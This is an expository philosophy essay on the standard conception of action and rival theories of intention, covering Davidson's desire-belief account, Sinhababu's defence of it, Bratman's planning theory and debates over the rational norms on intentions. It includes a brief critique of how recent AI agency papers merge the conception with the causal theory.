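# The Standard Conception of Action and the Nature of Intentions

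## What the standard conception says

The standard conception of action is a philosophical view about what separates the things a being does from the things that merely happen to it. The view holds that intentional action is more basic than action, so explaining what an action is has to start with what it is to do something intentionally. It also holds that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Markus Schlosser states the view this way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* and traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

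A person can raise their arm, but the arm can also simply go up, for example when someone tickles them in their sleep. A film of the two movements might show no difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in 1953 what is left over after one subtracts the arm's going up from the person's raising it. On a common reading of his question, an action is an ordinary event with something added, and the task is to find the addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes this reading as contested. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume looked for the addition among the causes of the movement, such as a desire, a volition or an act of will. Critics of the reading doubt that raising an arm can be divided into simpler parts. Anscombe argued that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning some extra feature it has at the time.

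In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009), Kieran Setiya distinguishes two projects. The ambitious project is to explain acting intentionally in terms of events of which the person is not the agent, such as nerves firing and arms rising. The modest one is to assume that someone is raising an arm and say what more is needed for them to be raising it intentionally. The standard conception does not require the ambitious project. One can hold that action depends on intentional action and still think that Wittgenstein's subtraction question has no answer.

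### One event under several descriptions

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson used the events of a morning to illustrate the difference between what a person does and what happens to him. The sound of a violin woke him; he dozed, got up, washed, poured some coffee, stumbled on the edge of a rug and spilled the coffee. Washing is something he did, stumbling is something that happened to him, and dozing is perhaps a borderline case. Grammar does not settle the matter, since "I contracted malaria" has the same form as "I danced", and "he spilled the coffee" fits three different cases: he spills it on purpose, he empties the cup on purpose thinking that it holds tea, or somebody jogs his hand. The spilling is his action in the first two cases because he is intentionally emptying the cup. It is not his action in the third, because he is not intentionally spilling anything.

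Davidson concluded from such cases that an event is a person's action if and only if the person did it intentionally under at least one description.

In Davidson's best-known example, someone comes home and flicks a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, unknown to the person, alerts a burglar. Davidson holds that the person has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar", since the person had no idea that a burglar was there. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because it is the same event as turning on the light.

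So an event is intentional only under a description. If "intentional" divided events into two classes, the flick of the switch would belong to both. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although the man is Polonius and there is only one killing. An event is an action, by contrast, if and only if it is intentional under at least one description, and that does not depend on which description anyone uses for it.

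Unintentional actions then derive from intentional ones through their effects. Davidson calls this the "accordion effect", a name he borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Once a person has intentionally done one thing, each consequence supplies a further description of what the person did, so the description can be extended to alarming the burglar or narrowed to moving a finger. Suppose a naval officer presses a button to call a steward for tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer has sunk the *Bismarck* unintentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the same button, the ship would still have sunk, but nobody would count him as the agent. The only difference is that in the first case the sinking derives from his intentionally pressing the button.

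Mistakes fit the pattern too. Nobody misreads a sign intentionally, but a misreading is a reading, and the reading is intentional. The criterion does not, however, count every effect of an action as an action. Davidson walked into the dining room intentionally, and this caused him to trip. He brought the trip about, but the trip itself was a separate event from his walking.

Alvin Goldman (1970) counted actions differently from Davidson. He held that turning on the light and alerting the burglar can be two actions, the first of which "generates" the second. On that view, alerting the burglar is an unintentional action because an intentional action generated it. Schlosser treats this as another way of spelling out the same claim. That seems right, because Goldman and Davidson disagree about how many actions there are, but on both views the unintentional action depends on the intentional one.

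The criterion does not explain what it is to do something intentionally. Davidson acknowledged this, complaining that he was explaining an obscure notion by a more obscure one. He spent much of the essay looking for a mark of agency that makes no use of intention, then gave up the search. The first half of the conception therefore replaces the question of what action is with the question of what intentional action is, which the claim about reasons begins to answer.

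### Acting for a reason

The reasons in question are motivating reasons, the considerations for which someone acts, whether or not they are any good. If a driver turns left at a fork to get to Katmandu, getting to Katmandu is the driver's reason for turning left, even if the road to Katmandu goes right. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense used to ask for reasons of this kind. For Davidson, a reason explains an action only if it lets us see something the agent saw in the action, some feature that the agent wanted, valued or thought obligatory.

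Both took from Aristotle the idea that such a reason can be set out as a practical syllogism, a short argument that ends in an action. The major premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the minor premise to the agent's view of how to reach it. In the light example, the person's goal is to have the light on, they think flicking this switch will do it, and so they flick it. Neither author supposed that people recite such arguments to themselves. Anscombe thought the syllogism serves to show an order among the descriptions of what someone is doing, and that it is absurd to set it out in full as a record of what goes on in the mind.

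A reason explains an action only under certain descriptions, just as an action is intentional only under some. The wish to turn on the light explains why the person flicked the switch, but not why they alerted the burglar. If reasons explained events regardless of description, anyone who agreed that flicking the switch and alerting the burglar were the same action would have to conclude that the person alerted the burglar out of a wish to turn on the light. The two claims are connected largely because, at least in simple cases, the descriptions under which an action is intentional are the ones under which the agent's reasons explain it.

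In their early work, Anscombe and Davidson held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Davidson thought that even the answer "for no reason" could fit this view, if it means that there was no further reason besides wanting to do the thing. Many later philosophers accept the weaker claim that people typically act for reasons when they act intentionally. Schlosser's phrase, "a close connection", covers both positions. It is so loose that an intentional action done for no reason at all would refute Anscombe and Davidson's early view but not the standard conception, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample to the conception.

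### Three uses of the word "intention"

Acting intentionally, the subject so far, is one of three ways of talking about intention that Anscombe set out at the start of her book. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a parallel division, which *Intention in Action* illustrates with a trip to Glasgow. Someone who intends to go to Glasgow tomorrow but has not yet done anything about it has an intention for the future, also called a prospective intention. When they later buy a ticket, they do so intentionally. They also buy it with the intention of going to Glasgow, which is the intention with which they act.

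Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" is merely ambiguous, and Setiya takes the main task of the philosophy of intention to be finding what unites its three uses. One approach tries to explain acting intentionally in terms of a mental state of intending, which the person is already in the day before buying the ticket. Another starts from the action under way and treats the intention for the future as a kind of early stage of it.

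In 1963 Davidson regarded the intention with which someone acts as the basic notion. He held that the phrase redescribes the action in terms of its reason and does not refer to a state or thing of any kind. Later, in the introduction to his essays, he wrote that he had been wrong to expect intentions for the future to be simple. He had found them the hardest of the three notions to understand, and they came to seem the one on which the others depend.

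The two claims of the standard conception concern action, acting intentionally and acting for reasons. They do not refer to intentions for the future or to the intentions with which people act. Someone who intends to go to Glasgow but has done nothing about it has an intention, but there is not yet any action for the conception to classify.

### Conception and theory

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls Anscombe's *Intention* the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action, and Davidson's essay took up much of it, including the idea that one action has many descriptions, the link between acting intentionally and acting for a reason, and the practical syllogism. But Davidson rejected Anscombe's view that a motive is not a cause at all. He argued that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action, and that otherwise we cannot make sense of the word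 "because" in "she did it because she wanted the light on".

Schlosser uses this disagreement to separate the standard conception, which the two authors share, from what he calls the standard theory, which builds on Davidson alone. According to the theory, something is an intentional action, done for reasons, if and only if the right mental states and events cause it in the right way. The right states and events are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view, such as desires, beliefs and intentions. The phrase "in the right way" excludes deviant causal chains, in which the mental states and events cause the movement by a freak route. The theory is also called the "causal theory of action" and the "standard story".

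The last of these names comes from the philosopher David Velleman, who in 1992 set the story out as a sequence in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on action. The agent wants some end and believes that a certain action is a means to it. This desire and belief jointly cause an intention to take that action, and the intention causes the corresponding movements of the agent's body. In the case of the light, a desire to have the light on and a belief about the switch cause an intention to flick the switch, and the intention causes the finger to move. In Davidson's 1963 essay, the desire and belief caused the action with no intention in between. Philosophers added the intention as they became convinced, as Davidson eventually did, that intending involves more than wanting and believing.

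In the full theory, the causal part explains what makes flicking the switch intentional. It does not by itself explain why alerting the burglar is an action, since the agent had no desire or intention to do that. The standard conception explains this by counting the alerting as an action because of its relation to the flicking.

One can also accept the standard conception but reject the causal theory of action. On non-causal accounts, giving someone's reason makes the action intelligible by revealing its goal, and having a goal is not a matter of being in a state that causes bodily movement. Schlosser adds that most philosophers reject such accounts, largely because of Davidson's argument. That may be why so many writers use one name for both the conception and the causal theory, or present them as a single view when describing what philosophers mean by agency.

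Recent work on artificial intelligence often combines the standard conception of agency with the claim that mental states cause intentional action. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, reports a common view that agency is the capacity for intentional action and, in the same sentence, describes intentional action as action caused by mental states, citing Schlosser. *Active Inference* (2026) includes causation by mental states in its definition of agency, on the ground that causes make an action explainable. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) joins Schlosser's description of the conception to his description of the theory and presents the result as the concern of philosophers in general. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) is more careful. It gives the capacity to act intentionally as a standard definition of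 agency, then says that acting intentionally is "often linked" to mental causes, which some philosophers leave out of their accounts.

The slip is not always harmful. The condition Ward goes on to apply, that it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals, requires no particular causal history. But the slip can lead someone to decide a case without the necessary argument. Suppose someone shows that a machine has no inner states that could play the part of a desire or an intention in Velleman's sequence. It follows from the standard theory that the machine does not act intentionally, but reaching that conclusion from the standard conception requires a further argument that only a being with such inner states can act for reasons.

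### From action to agency

The standard conception of action yields what Schlosser calls the standard conception of agency, on which a being is an agent if and only if it has the capacity to act intentionally. It exercises that capacity in its intentional actions and in the unintentional ones that derive from them, so the person who alerts the burglar exercises agency too. On the standard theory, the capacity consists in a functional organisation by which the being's desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

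This use of the word "agent" is narrow. In a much wider use, a fire is an agent when it burns a log. Some philosophers object to the narrow use because they think agency is rooted in a power to start things, which an agent may use spontaneously, with no reason or prior intention. Others object with simpler creatures in mind. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Schlosser suggests conceding that there are more basic kinds of agency and reading the standard theory as an account of one central kind, intentional agency. If we read the conception of agency the same way, a bacterium that cannot act intentionally lacks intentional agency but may still be an agent of a more basic kind.

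Current definitions often require more than the capacity to act intentionally. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), for example, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Neither claim of the standard conception mentions beliefs, desires or any other such states. Is the conception therefore neutral about what intentions are, so that people could accept it whether they take intentions to be combinations of desire and belief, take them to be plans, or doubt that they are mental states at all? And can it be used to test whether a dog, a company or a computer program is an agent, when the dispute is over whether such things have reasons at all?

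## Intentions explained by desires and beliefs

Davidson held in 1963 that acting with an intention involves only a suitable desire and belief and the action they cause. If he was right, the standard conception needs no separate theory of intention, because an account of acting for a reason already explains what it is to act with an intention.

### The primary reason

Davidson called the desire and the belief together the agent's primary reason. More exactly, a primary reason for an action under some description consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property. Davidson used "pro attitude" broadly to include moral views, social conventions, lasting traits such as a love of children, and passing whims. A pro attitude need not involve any judgement that the action is worth doing. A man may have a lifelong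 urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

A desire is general, and a belief connects it to a particular action. Many different actions would satisfy the desire to have the light on, since a person could act at slightly different moments or use either hand. The desire becomes a reason for this flick of this switch only because the person believes that flicking it will turn on the light. Davidson thought we could identify such a desire and belief whenever an explanation gives someone's reason for acting, even if it names only a motive. Someone who poisons a rival out of jealousy, for example, wants something that jealous people want, such as to harm the rival, and believes that the poison will do it.

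The notion of a primary reason allowed Davidson to treat talk of "the intention with which" someone acts as mere redescription. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the phrase indicates the primary reason that caused him to go. It doesn't specify whether, for example, he enjoys pleasing his mother or thinks it his duty. Either way, he has some pro attitude towards pleasing her and believes that going to church will please her.

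In a chapter for *A Companion to Davidson*, Luca Ferrero sees merit in this account partly because it adds no new kind of mental state and does not rely on acts of will. Acts of will explain action poorly. If willing is itself something a person does, it needs explaining as much as raising an arm does, and if it is not, the explanation rests on something more obscure than action.

### Two reasons for going to the barber

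When Davidson wrote, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites a cause of the kneeling. Davidson agreed that reasons make actions intelligible, for example by showing that a raised arm was a signal, but he argued that this account is incomplete.

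The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a desire and a belief make an action reasonable without being the reason for it. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both at Gus the Barber's. Either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make going there reasonable from his point of view. But suppose he went only for the haircut. Both pairs fit the action equally well, so we cannot tell from the fit alone which was his reason. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for cream soda did not. The demand that non-causal theorists supply another explanation became known as "Davidson's challenge". Some of them answer it by asking what Larry would have done if he had not wanted a haircut.

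Setiya has objected to desire-belief accounts that we seem to choose which of our reasons to act on. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, replied that people also have desires about which of their desires to act on, and that a strong enough one can keep other desires that favour an action from playing any part in it. In one of his examples, a king proposes to a poor woman called Jane. She wants to marry him for his kindness and not for his money, but she knows that she would have refused him if he had been a commoner. However much she would like his kindness to be her reason, it is not a strong enough motive on its own. The case supports Davidson, because the causal strength of Jane's motives limits which reasons she can act on.

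Still, Davidson's argument depends on the failure of rival accounts. He wrote that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for explaining actions by wants was that no other account seemed likely to explain the connection between a reason and an action.

### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden made the main opposing argument. According to Hume, a cause and its effect are logically independent, so one could have occurred without the other. But a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn would not count as intentionally signalling without wanting or intending to signal. Melden concluded that the desire and the action are logically connected, so the desire cannot cause the action.

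Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between the events described. A burn counts as a sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, yet the exposure and the burn are still two separate events. Redescribing the cause can turn any true causal claim into a logical truth. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", and "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone. In 1962, Annette Baier had already pointed out similar problems with Melden's argument.

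A stronger version of the objection puts the connection into the meaning of "want". On this view, to want the light on is just to do whatever one believes will turn it on. In that case the primary reason would entail the action, much as "it is water-soluble and was put in water" entails "it dissolved". Davidson answered that even this kind of explanation would give some information, since a thing can dissolve in water on one occasion without being soluble. He also thought that desires differ from solubility, which he treated as defined by a single test, because a desire also shows in feelings and in actions for which it is not the reason.

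Hume also held that causation requires laws, but nobody can state a strict law by which people who want a haircut go to the barber. Davidson accepted that every case of causation must fall under a law but denied that the law must use our words for the cause and the effect. Suppose that Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but no meteorologist would look for a law about events reported on those pages. In the same way, the laws that cover Larry's trip may be laws of neurology or physics that do not mention haircuts.

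A further worry was that desires and beliefs cannot cause actions, because they are states and only events can cause events. Davidson pointed out that the onset of a state is an event. For example, a driver's arm goes up when the driver notices the turning, and noticing it is an event.

These replies are convincing, but they only answer objections, so the positive case for causes still rests on the example of Larry and his two reasons.

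### Whether reasons are facts

If someone asks Larry why he is going to the barber, he will probably say that his hair is too long, without mentioning a belief or a desire. Philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez take such answers seriously. They argue that a reason is something that speaks in favour of an action, and that the length of Larry's hair, not his state of mind, speaks in favour of a haircut. If so, the belief and desire that make up Davidson's primary reason are not a reason for the action.

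Davidson knew that people explain actions by citing facts. "It will soothe your nerves" explains why he pours someone a drink just as well as a remark about what he wants. But he held that a fact explains an action only if the agent believes it. If you step on my toes, that explains why I step on yours only if I believe you did it, and my belief explains my retaliation even if it is false.

This suggests a reply that concedes half of the objection. Reasons are what mental states represent, not the mental states themselves. Larry's reason is that his hair is too long, but his belief that it is and his desire for it to be shorter cause him to set off. This reply works well for cases of mistake. If a bad mirror misled Larry and his hair is not too long, no such fact can be his reason, yet his trip is just as intentional. Someone who holds that reasons are facts can say that he acted on a merely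 apparent reason, but this describes how things seemed to him and so brings his mind back into the explanation.

The objection is therefore a good ground for dropping the word "reason" from "primary reason", but it does not refute the causal claim. Sinhababu mentions the dispute in a note and thinks that his question about how people choose their reasons arises whichever side is right.

### Intending without acting

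Davidson gave up his early view for a different reason. In 1978 he imagined someone who intends to build a squirrel house. This person may never have deliberated about it or decided to do it, and may never take any step towards building it. Davidson called this "pure intending". If an intention is only a way of redescribing an action, this person cannot have one, because there is no action to redescribe.

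Davidson thought we could not treat this as a special case and keep the old account for the rest, because almost every action takes time. When he writes the word "action", he begins with the letter "a", intending to write the other letters. His attitude toward those letters seems the same as it was just before he started writing. So if he was in a state of intending then, he is presumably in the same state while he writes.

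Setiya reports that most philosophers since Davidson have followed him in explaining intentional action by a mental state of intending. George Wilson disagreed, holding that anyone who intends to do something later is already doing something towards it, even if only biding their time. That seems forced for a plan that needs no preparation, such as Setiya's example of intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow.

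Davidson argued that an intention is not a belief about what one will do, since a man may write a will intending to provide for his children while doubting that he has managed it. Paul Grice, who thought that intending does require such a belief, imagined someone who says "I intend to go to that concert on Tuesday" and then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought that this person should have said "if I am not in prison". Davidson argued that countless things might keep someone from a concert, so no list of conditions could make the statement match what the speaker believes.

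He also had an argument he considered stronger. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to reef the mainsail because it would be a shame to capsize. The squall and the shame of capsizing are reasons to reef the sail, but they are evidence that the sailor will reef it only if we make further assumptions about the sailor's psychology.

An intention is not simply a desire either. Davidson wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wanted more. He suggested that desires and intentions are expressed by different kinds of judgement. Someone who wants to eat something sweet judges that an action is desirable in so far as it is eating something sweet. The same person may judge that an action is undesirable in so far as it is eating something poisonous, and some sweets are poisonous. Davidson called these prima facie judgements.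 Each concerns one feature of an action, so neither is enough to determine what to do. Someone who eats the sweet intentionally also judges that eating it is desirable, without the qualification "in so far as". For Davidson, an intention for the future is an unconditional, or "all-out", judgement of this kind about an action one has yet to perform.

Davidson's solution was that the judgement of desirability covers only future actions consistent with what the person believes about the future. Without this limit, judging it desirable to eat a sweet would mean judging it desirable to eat even a poisoned one, which would be mad. For example, someone may intend to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow, though he will not eat one if he is not hungry. Because he expects to be hungry, he need not add "if I am hungry" to his intention. His having the intention depends on this belief, but the belief is not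 part of what he intends.

### Weakness of will

Davidson developed the distinction between the two kinds of judgement in a 1969 essay to explain how people can act against their better judgement. He defined weakness of will as intentionally doing one thing while believing one could do another and judging that, all things considered, the other would be better.

The practical syllogism makes even ordinary conflict hard to understand. Suppose that a lie would save a life. The principles that any act that saves a life is right and that any lie is wrong then imply that the lie is both right and wrong. Davidson compared this with forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red evening sky makes it unlikely, and both can occur on the same evening. Nobody should conclude that it almost certainly will rain and that it almost certainly will not. Each sign supports a claim about how likely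 rain is given that sign.

He treated reasons in the same way. Let pf(a is better than b, r) mean that consideration r makes a prima facie better than b. One can then accept both

pf(a is better than b, r) and pf(b is better than a, s)

without contradiction. Let e stand for everything the person considers relevant. The judgement that a is better all things considered is pf(a is better than b, e). It takes in all the person's reasons, but it is still relative to them. Action goes with the unconditional judgement, "a is better than b".

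A smoker may light up even though their reasons, taken together, favour abstaining. Such a smoker accepts pf(abstaining is better than smoking, e) but judges outright that smoking is better. These judgements don't contradict each other, but the smoker is irrational because he or she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, the rule that one should do what all one's available relevant reasons favour.

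This explains how weakness of will is possible, but it allows only one kind. Many smokers would say that they judge without qualification that they ought not to light this cigarette, but light it anyway. On Davidson's account, they must be wrong about their own judgement. Ferrero points out that if an intention is the all-out judgement, nobody can make the judgement without forming the intention, or form an intention that goes against it. Davidson's essay revived discussion of the subject, but Ferrero thinks it persuaded few people to accept its solution.

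### Choosing between equals

Michael Bratman, who takes intentions to be plans, used the example of a driver going to San Francisco to raise a different difficulty. The driver knows that Route 101 and Route 280 are equally good. In Davidson's 1969 account, unconditional judgements were comparisons, such as "a is better than b". The driver does not think that either route is better, so on this account the driver cannot intend to take either, even though people often settle such choices.

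In 1978 Davidson stated the judgement without a comparison, as "this action is desirable". That does not help much, because the driver may judge both taking 101 and taking 280 desirable. If each judgement is an intention, the driver intends to take both routes while knowing that this is impossible. Davidson could reply that the driver makes only one of the judgements, but then nothing about the routes would explain why the driver makes that one, and "judging 101 desirable" would just mean deciding to take 101.

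Suppose the driver has somehow settled on 101. At the turning, the two routes are still equally good. If an intention only records how good the options are, the driver has no reason to stick to 101 and might as well start deliberating again. Bratman thought that we do not treat our decisions like this, and that a driver who had decided on 101 would need some reason to switch. Davidson's account does not accommodate this, and he did not try to make it do so. He compared a present intention to "an interim report" and said that it need not be anything like a commitment.

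### Desires and beliefs again

Some philosophers think that Davidson gave up too early. Sinhababu holds that desires and beliefs are enough to make an intention for the future, provided they are arranged in the right way. Someone intends that a certain thing come about if they meet three conditions:

1. They desire it.
2. They believe that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the thing more likely.
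3. If they came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would start them behaving in that way without further practical reasoning.

The intention is the desire that meets these conditions. This account covers the squirrel house case because the third condition concerns what the would-be builder would do when the time came, so the building need not have started. It also distinguishes intending from merely wanting. The force behind an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action would raise the chance of satisfying it. Davidson's wish to see London produced less force than his competing wishes, so he did not intend to go. A basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line as time runs out does intend the ball to go in, however unlikely that is.

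Sinhababu presents the conditions as sufficient for an intention and as a description of how human minds produce one. He grants that other beings could have intentions that do not consist of beliefs and desires, and he accepts Bratman's point that we could build artificial intelligences with such intentions.

Commitment is harder to explain. Bratman pointed out that a person may want most of all to go to the library at noon and still be wondering whether to go to a concert instead, whereas someone who intends to go to the library has normally stopped wondering. In 1998 Michael Ridge tried to account for this by adding a desire not to deliberate further unless new and relevant information turns up. Sinhababu objects that desires direct our attention to whatever bears on their satisfaction, so someone with Ridge's extra desire would watch their own mind for signs of deliberation. Most people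 who have made up their minds don't do this. A person with an empty afternoon can also have intentions without caring whether they deliberate further.

Sinhababu thinks our tendency to stick with our intentions needs little explanation, because we seldom reconsider any attitude until something prompts us to. He thinks the way an intention keeps out conflicting ones does need explaining, and he attributes it to belief. People who intend to be at the library at noon usually believe that they will be there, and they do not plan to do things at noon that they believe they will be unable to do. He counts it as an advantage that the same account explains why commitment sometimes fails. For example, Susie intends to leave Robert, who steals her money, and she knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, seeing and hearing him strengthens her desire to stay, and she changes her mind without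 having learned anything new.

This account explains well why people mostly keep to their intentions, but it does less well where the belief is missing. If someone intends to go to the gym tomorrow but doubts that they will, the account gives them little reason not to plan to spend the same hour at the cinema too. Yet the two plans seem to conflict whatever the person expects. Sinhababu says that he is not offering a theory of what makes action rational, so he can leave the conflict unexplained. But the example of the driver on Route 101 suggested that part of what we want to understand about commitment is why abandoning a decision for no reason seems to be a mistake.

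The phrase "without further practical reasoning" is also important to the third condition because it distinguishes someone who has made up their mind from someone who is still wondering. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature*, King (2018) contrasts intention with practical reasoning and asks for a clearer account of intention.

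An example from Alfred Mele shows why that matters. Alan wants more than anything to humiliate Carl at a party later today. He thinks this would be wrong and decides to resist, but he has resisted such urges only about a quarter of the time, so he expects to give in. He believes the party will give him a chance to humiliate Carl, and when it comes, his desire will probably move him to act without further thought. He seems to meet Sinhababu's conditions for intending to humiliate Carl. Yet he has decided not to, and most people would say that he intends to behave himself and fears he will fail. A defender of the desire-belief view could insist that Alan does intend to humiliate Carl, but would then have to accept that a person can intend to do what they have just sincerely decided not to do.

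## Intentions as plans

Alan's strongest desire is to humiliate Carl, but he plans to behave himself at the party. On Michael Bratman's theory, what Alan intends depends on his plan. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) described people as planning creatures who often decide what to do well in advance, and he argued that intentions are typically parts of larger plans. By a plan he meant the mental state of having a plan, which belongs in the same category as desires and beliefs but does not consist of them. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the view that intending is a plan-like state, but describes it as overwhelmingly predominant in philosophy.

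Bratman started from intentions for the future, whereas Anscombe had started from action already under way. One of his reasons was that it sounds odd to say you intend to start your car when you are already starting it. Hart had called these future intentions "bare", but Bratman thought the name obscured what they do, since a person may already be fitting other plans around them.

### What a plan does

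The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Bratman's theory with a choice between holidays. Someone, whom we can call Anna, can take one holiday a year and has narrowed the choice to Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie. She finds them equally desirable and could go on comparing them indefinitely. By forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach, she settles the question and stops deliberating, although she thinks no better of Daytona Beach than before.

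Like the driver's choice between Route 101 and Route 280, this is a problem for the view that an intention is a judgement about what is best. Eugene Chislenko defends that view by suggesting that someone faced with equal options can drift until one stands out, as a donkey between two bales of hay may find itself slightly nearer to one. Setiya replies that this doesn't help when the options are too different to count as equal. If Anna can't say whether a week on the beach would be better or worse than a week in Poughkeepsie, a slightly cheaper hotel in one place need not settle the question.

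Once Anna has decided, her intention resists reconsideration. She could still change her mind if, say, a hurricane were on its way. But if she reopened the question every morning, she would not have settled anything, and there would be no point in booking a hotel.

Her plan is also partial. She has decided where to go but not how long to stay, where to sleep or what to do there, and her intention prompts her to work these things out. Each decision can raise further questions. If she plans to take snacks, she has to decide which ones, where to buy them and how to get to the shop. If she merely wanted to see the beach, she would not have to answer these questions.

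Because the plan is stable, Anna can coordinate her own actions and coordinate with other people. She can ask for the right week off and turn down other invitations for it, and a friend can book the room next to hers. When the day comes, the intention makes her set off. Bratman called intentions "conduct-controlling" for this reason.

Bratman described his 1984 argument against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs as indirect. He outlined a theory of intentions as distinct states and took its plausibility as evidence against the reduction. A defender of the older views can explain some of the functions of intentions without positing a distinct state. Setiya points out that a judgement can also prompt reasoning about means, as when Anna thinks that she ought to go to Daytona Beach, that this requires a hotel, and that she therefore ought to book one. Memory may be enough to preserve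 such a judgement. The case for a distinct state therefore rests heavily on choices between equally good options and on the standards that we apply to plans but not to desires.

### The norms on plans

Anna can want to spend the same week in both places without being irrational, but she makes a mistake if she intends to do so knowing that she can't. Bratman distinguished two kinds of consistency. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all fit into a single plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if they could all fit into a plan that is also consistent with the person's beliefs. Bratman held that rationality requires strong consistency, other things being equal, because a plan is of little use for coordination unless it suits the world the planner expects to be in.

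This does not require Anna to believe that she will go. Bratman gave the example of intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that, once on his bike, he may go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He does not believe that he will stop, but he also does not believe that he won't, so his intention is consistent with his beliefs.

If Grice was right that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, intentions must be consistent because beliefs must be. Bratman thought that the bookshop case counted against Grice's claim. It does not help to require only a belief that one will more likely than not succeed. Suppose someone thinks each of two unrelated errands has a 60 per cent chance of getting done. They could then intend to do each errand but could not rationally intend to do both, since the chance of doing both is only 36 per cent. Yet intentions are useful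 largely because we can combine them into one plan.

Under a further norm, means-end coherence, if you intend an end and believe that you must intend a certain means to achieve it, you should intend the means. The norm applies only if you believe that intending the means is necessary, not just that the means is necessary. In *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, Núñez (2020) repeats John Broome's example of a traveller who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to do so. A neighbour's donkey wakes the traveller at six every morning, so the traveller doesn't need to intend to wake then.

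There is less agreement about what stability requires. Bratman once proposed, roughly, that we should not abandon an intention if we would regret having done so once the time for the planned action had passed. The philosopher Richard Holton emphasises temptation, which we can resist by forming resolutions, or intentions to stand by our intentions. Another approach is to judge habits of reconsidering by their long-run results, and each decision to reconsider by the habit behind it. In a later paper, Bratman argued for a restricted version of this approach for reflective people like us, but conjectured that an unrestricted version might suit the design of artificial planners with limited resources.

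Bratman did not think that forming an intention gives a person a new reason to act, so he needed another explanation of why anyone should obey these norms. If intentions did give new reasons, someone could justify carrying out a foolish decision just by making it, which philosophers call "bootstrapping". *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* gives the example of someone who intends to assassinate the president. That intention does not mean they should intend to hire an assassin. Means-end coherence also seems to be a strict demand, and a new reason would be too weak to explain it because it would be just one consideration among many.

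Many philosophers therefore take the norms to forbid combinations of attitudes. The would-be assassin violates such a norm by intending the killing and believing that it requires intending to hire someone, while not intending to hire anyone. Giving up the intention to kill satisfies this norm just as well as forming the intention to hire someone.

Bratman originally defended the norms on practical grounds, arguing that people whose plans are consistent, coherent and stable tend to get more of what they rationally want. Setiya compares this to the view that good results justify a practice such as promising, even though keeping a particular promise may do more harm than good. If the benefits of the practice give us a reason to perform each act that falls under it, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they do not, Bratman has shown only that a habit of reasoning irrationally can be beneficial.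 He has since added that coherent plans are part of governing oneself, which he thinks is valuable for its own sake.

### Whether the norms are real

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Raz denied that there is a special kind of rationality concerned with means and ends. If Anna has a reason to go to Daytona Beach, she already has a reason to do what would help her get there, and if she doesn't book a room, she fails to respond to that reason. A blog post, *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), quotes Raz's example of a teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well but does not. This is weakness of will about an end. If the teacher does care, and thinks detailed comments on essays are essential to good teaching, but does not write them, he shows the same weakness about a means. As Wallace explains in *Comment on Raz* (2005), Raz still counted as virtues the dispositions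 that generally help us achieve what we set out to do.

Niko Kolodny went further in 2008 and argued that consistency between intentions is a myth too. In his view, there are reasons for and against particular attitudes but no rules against combinations of them. When two intentions conflict, our reasons will normally count against at least one of them, and we mistake this for a rule against having both. This explanation is less convincing when the options are equally good. Anna had good enough reason to intend either holiday, so the problem with intending both seems to be the combination itself. A defender of Kolodny could answer that once she intends one, she has no good reason to intend the other.

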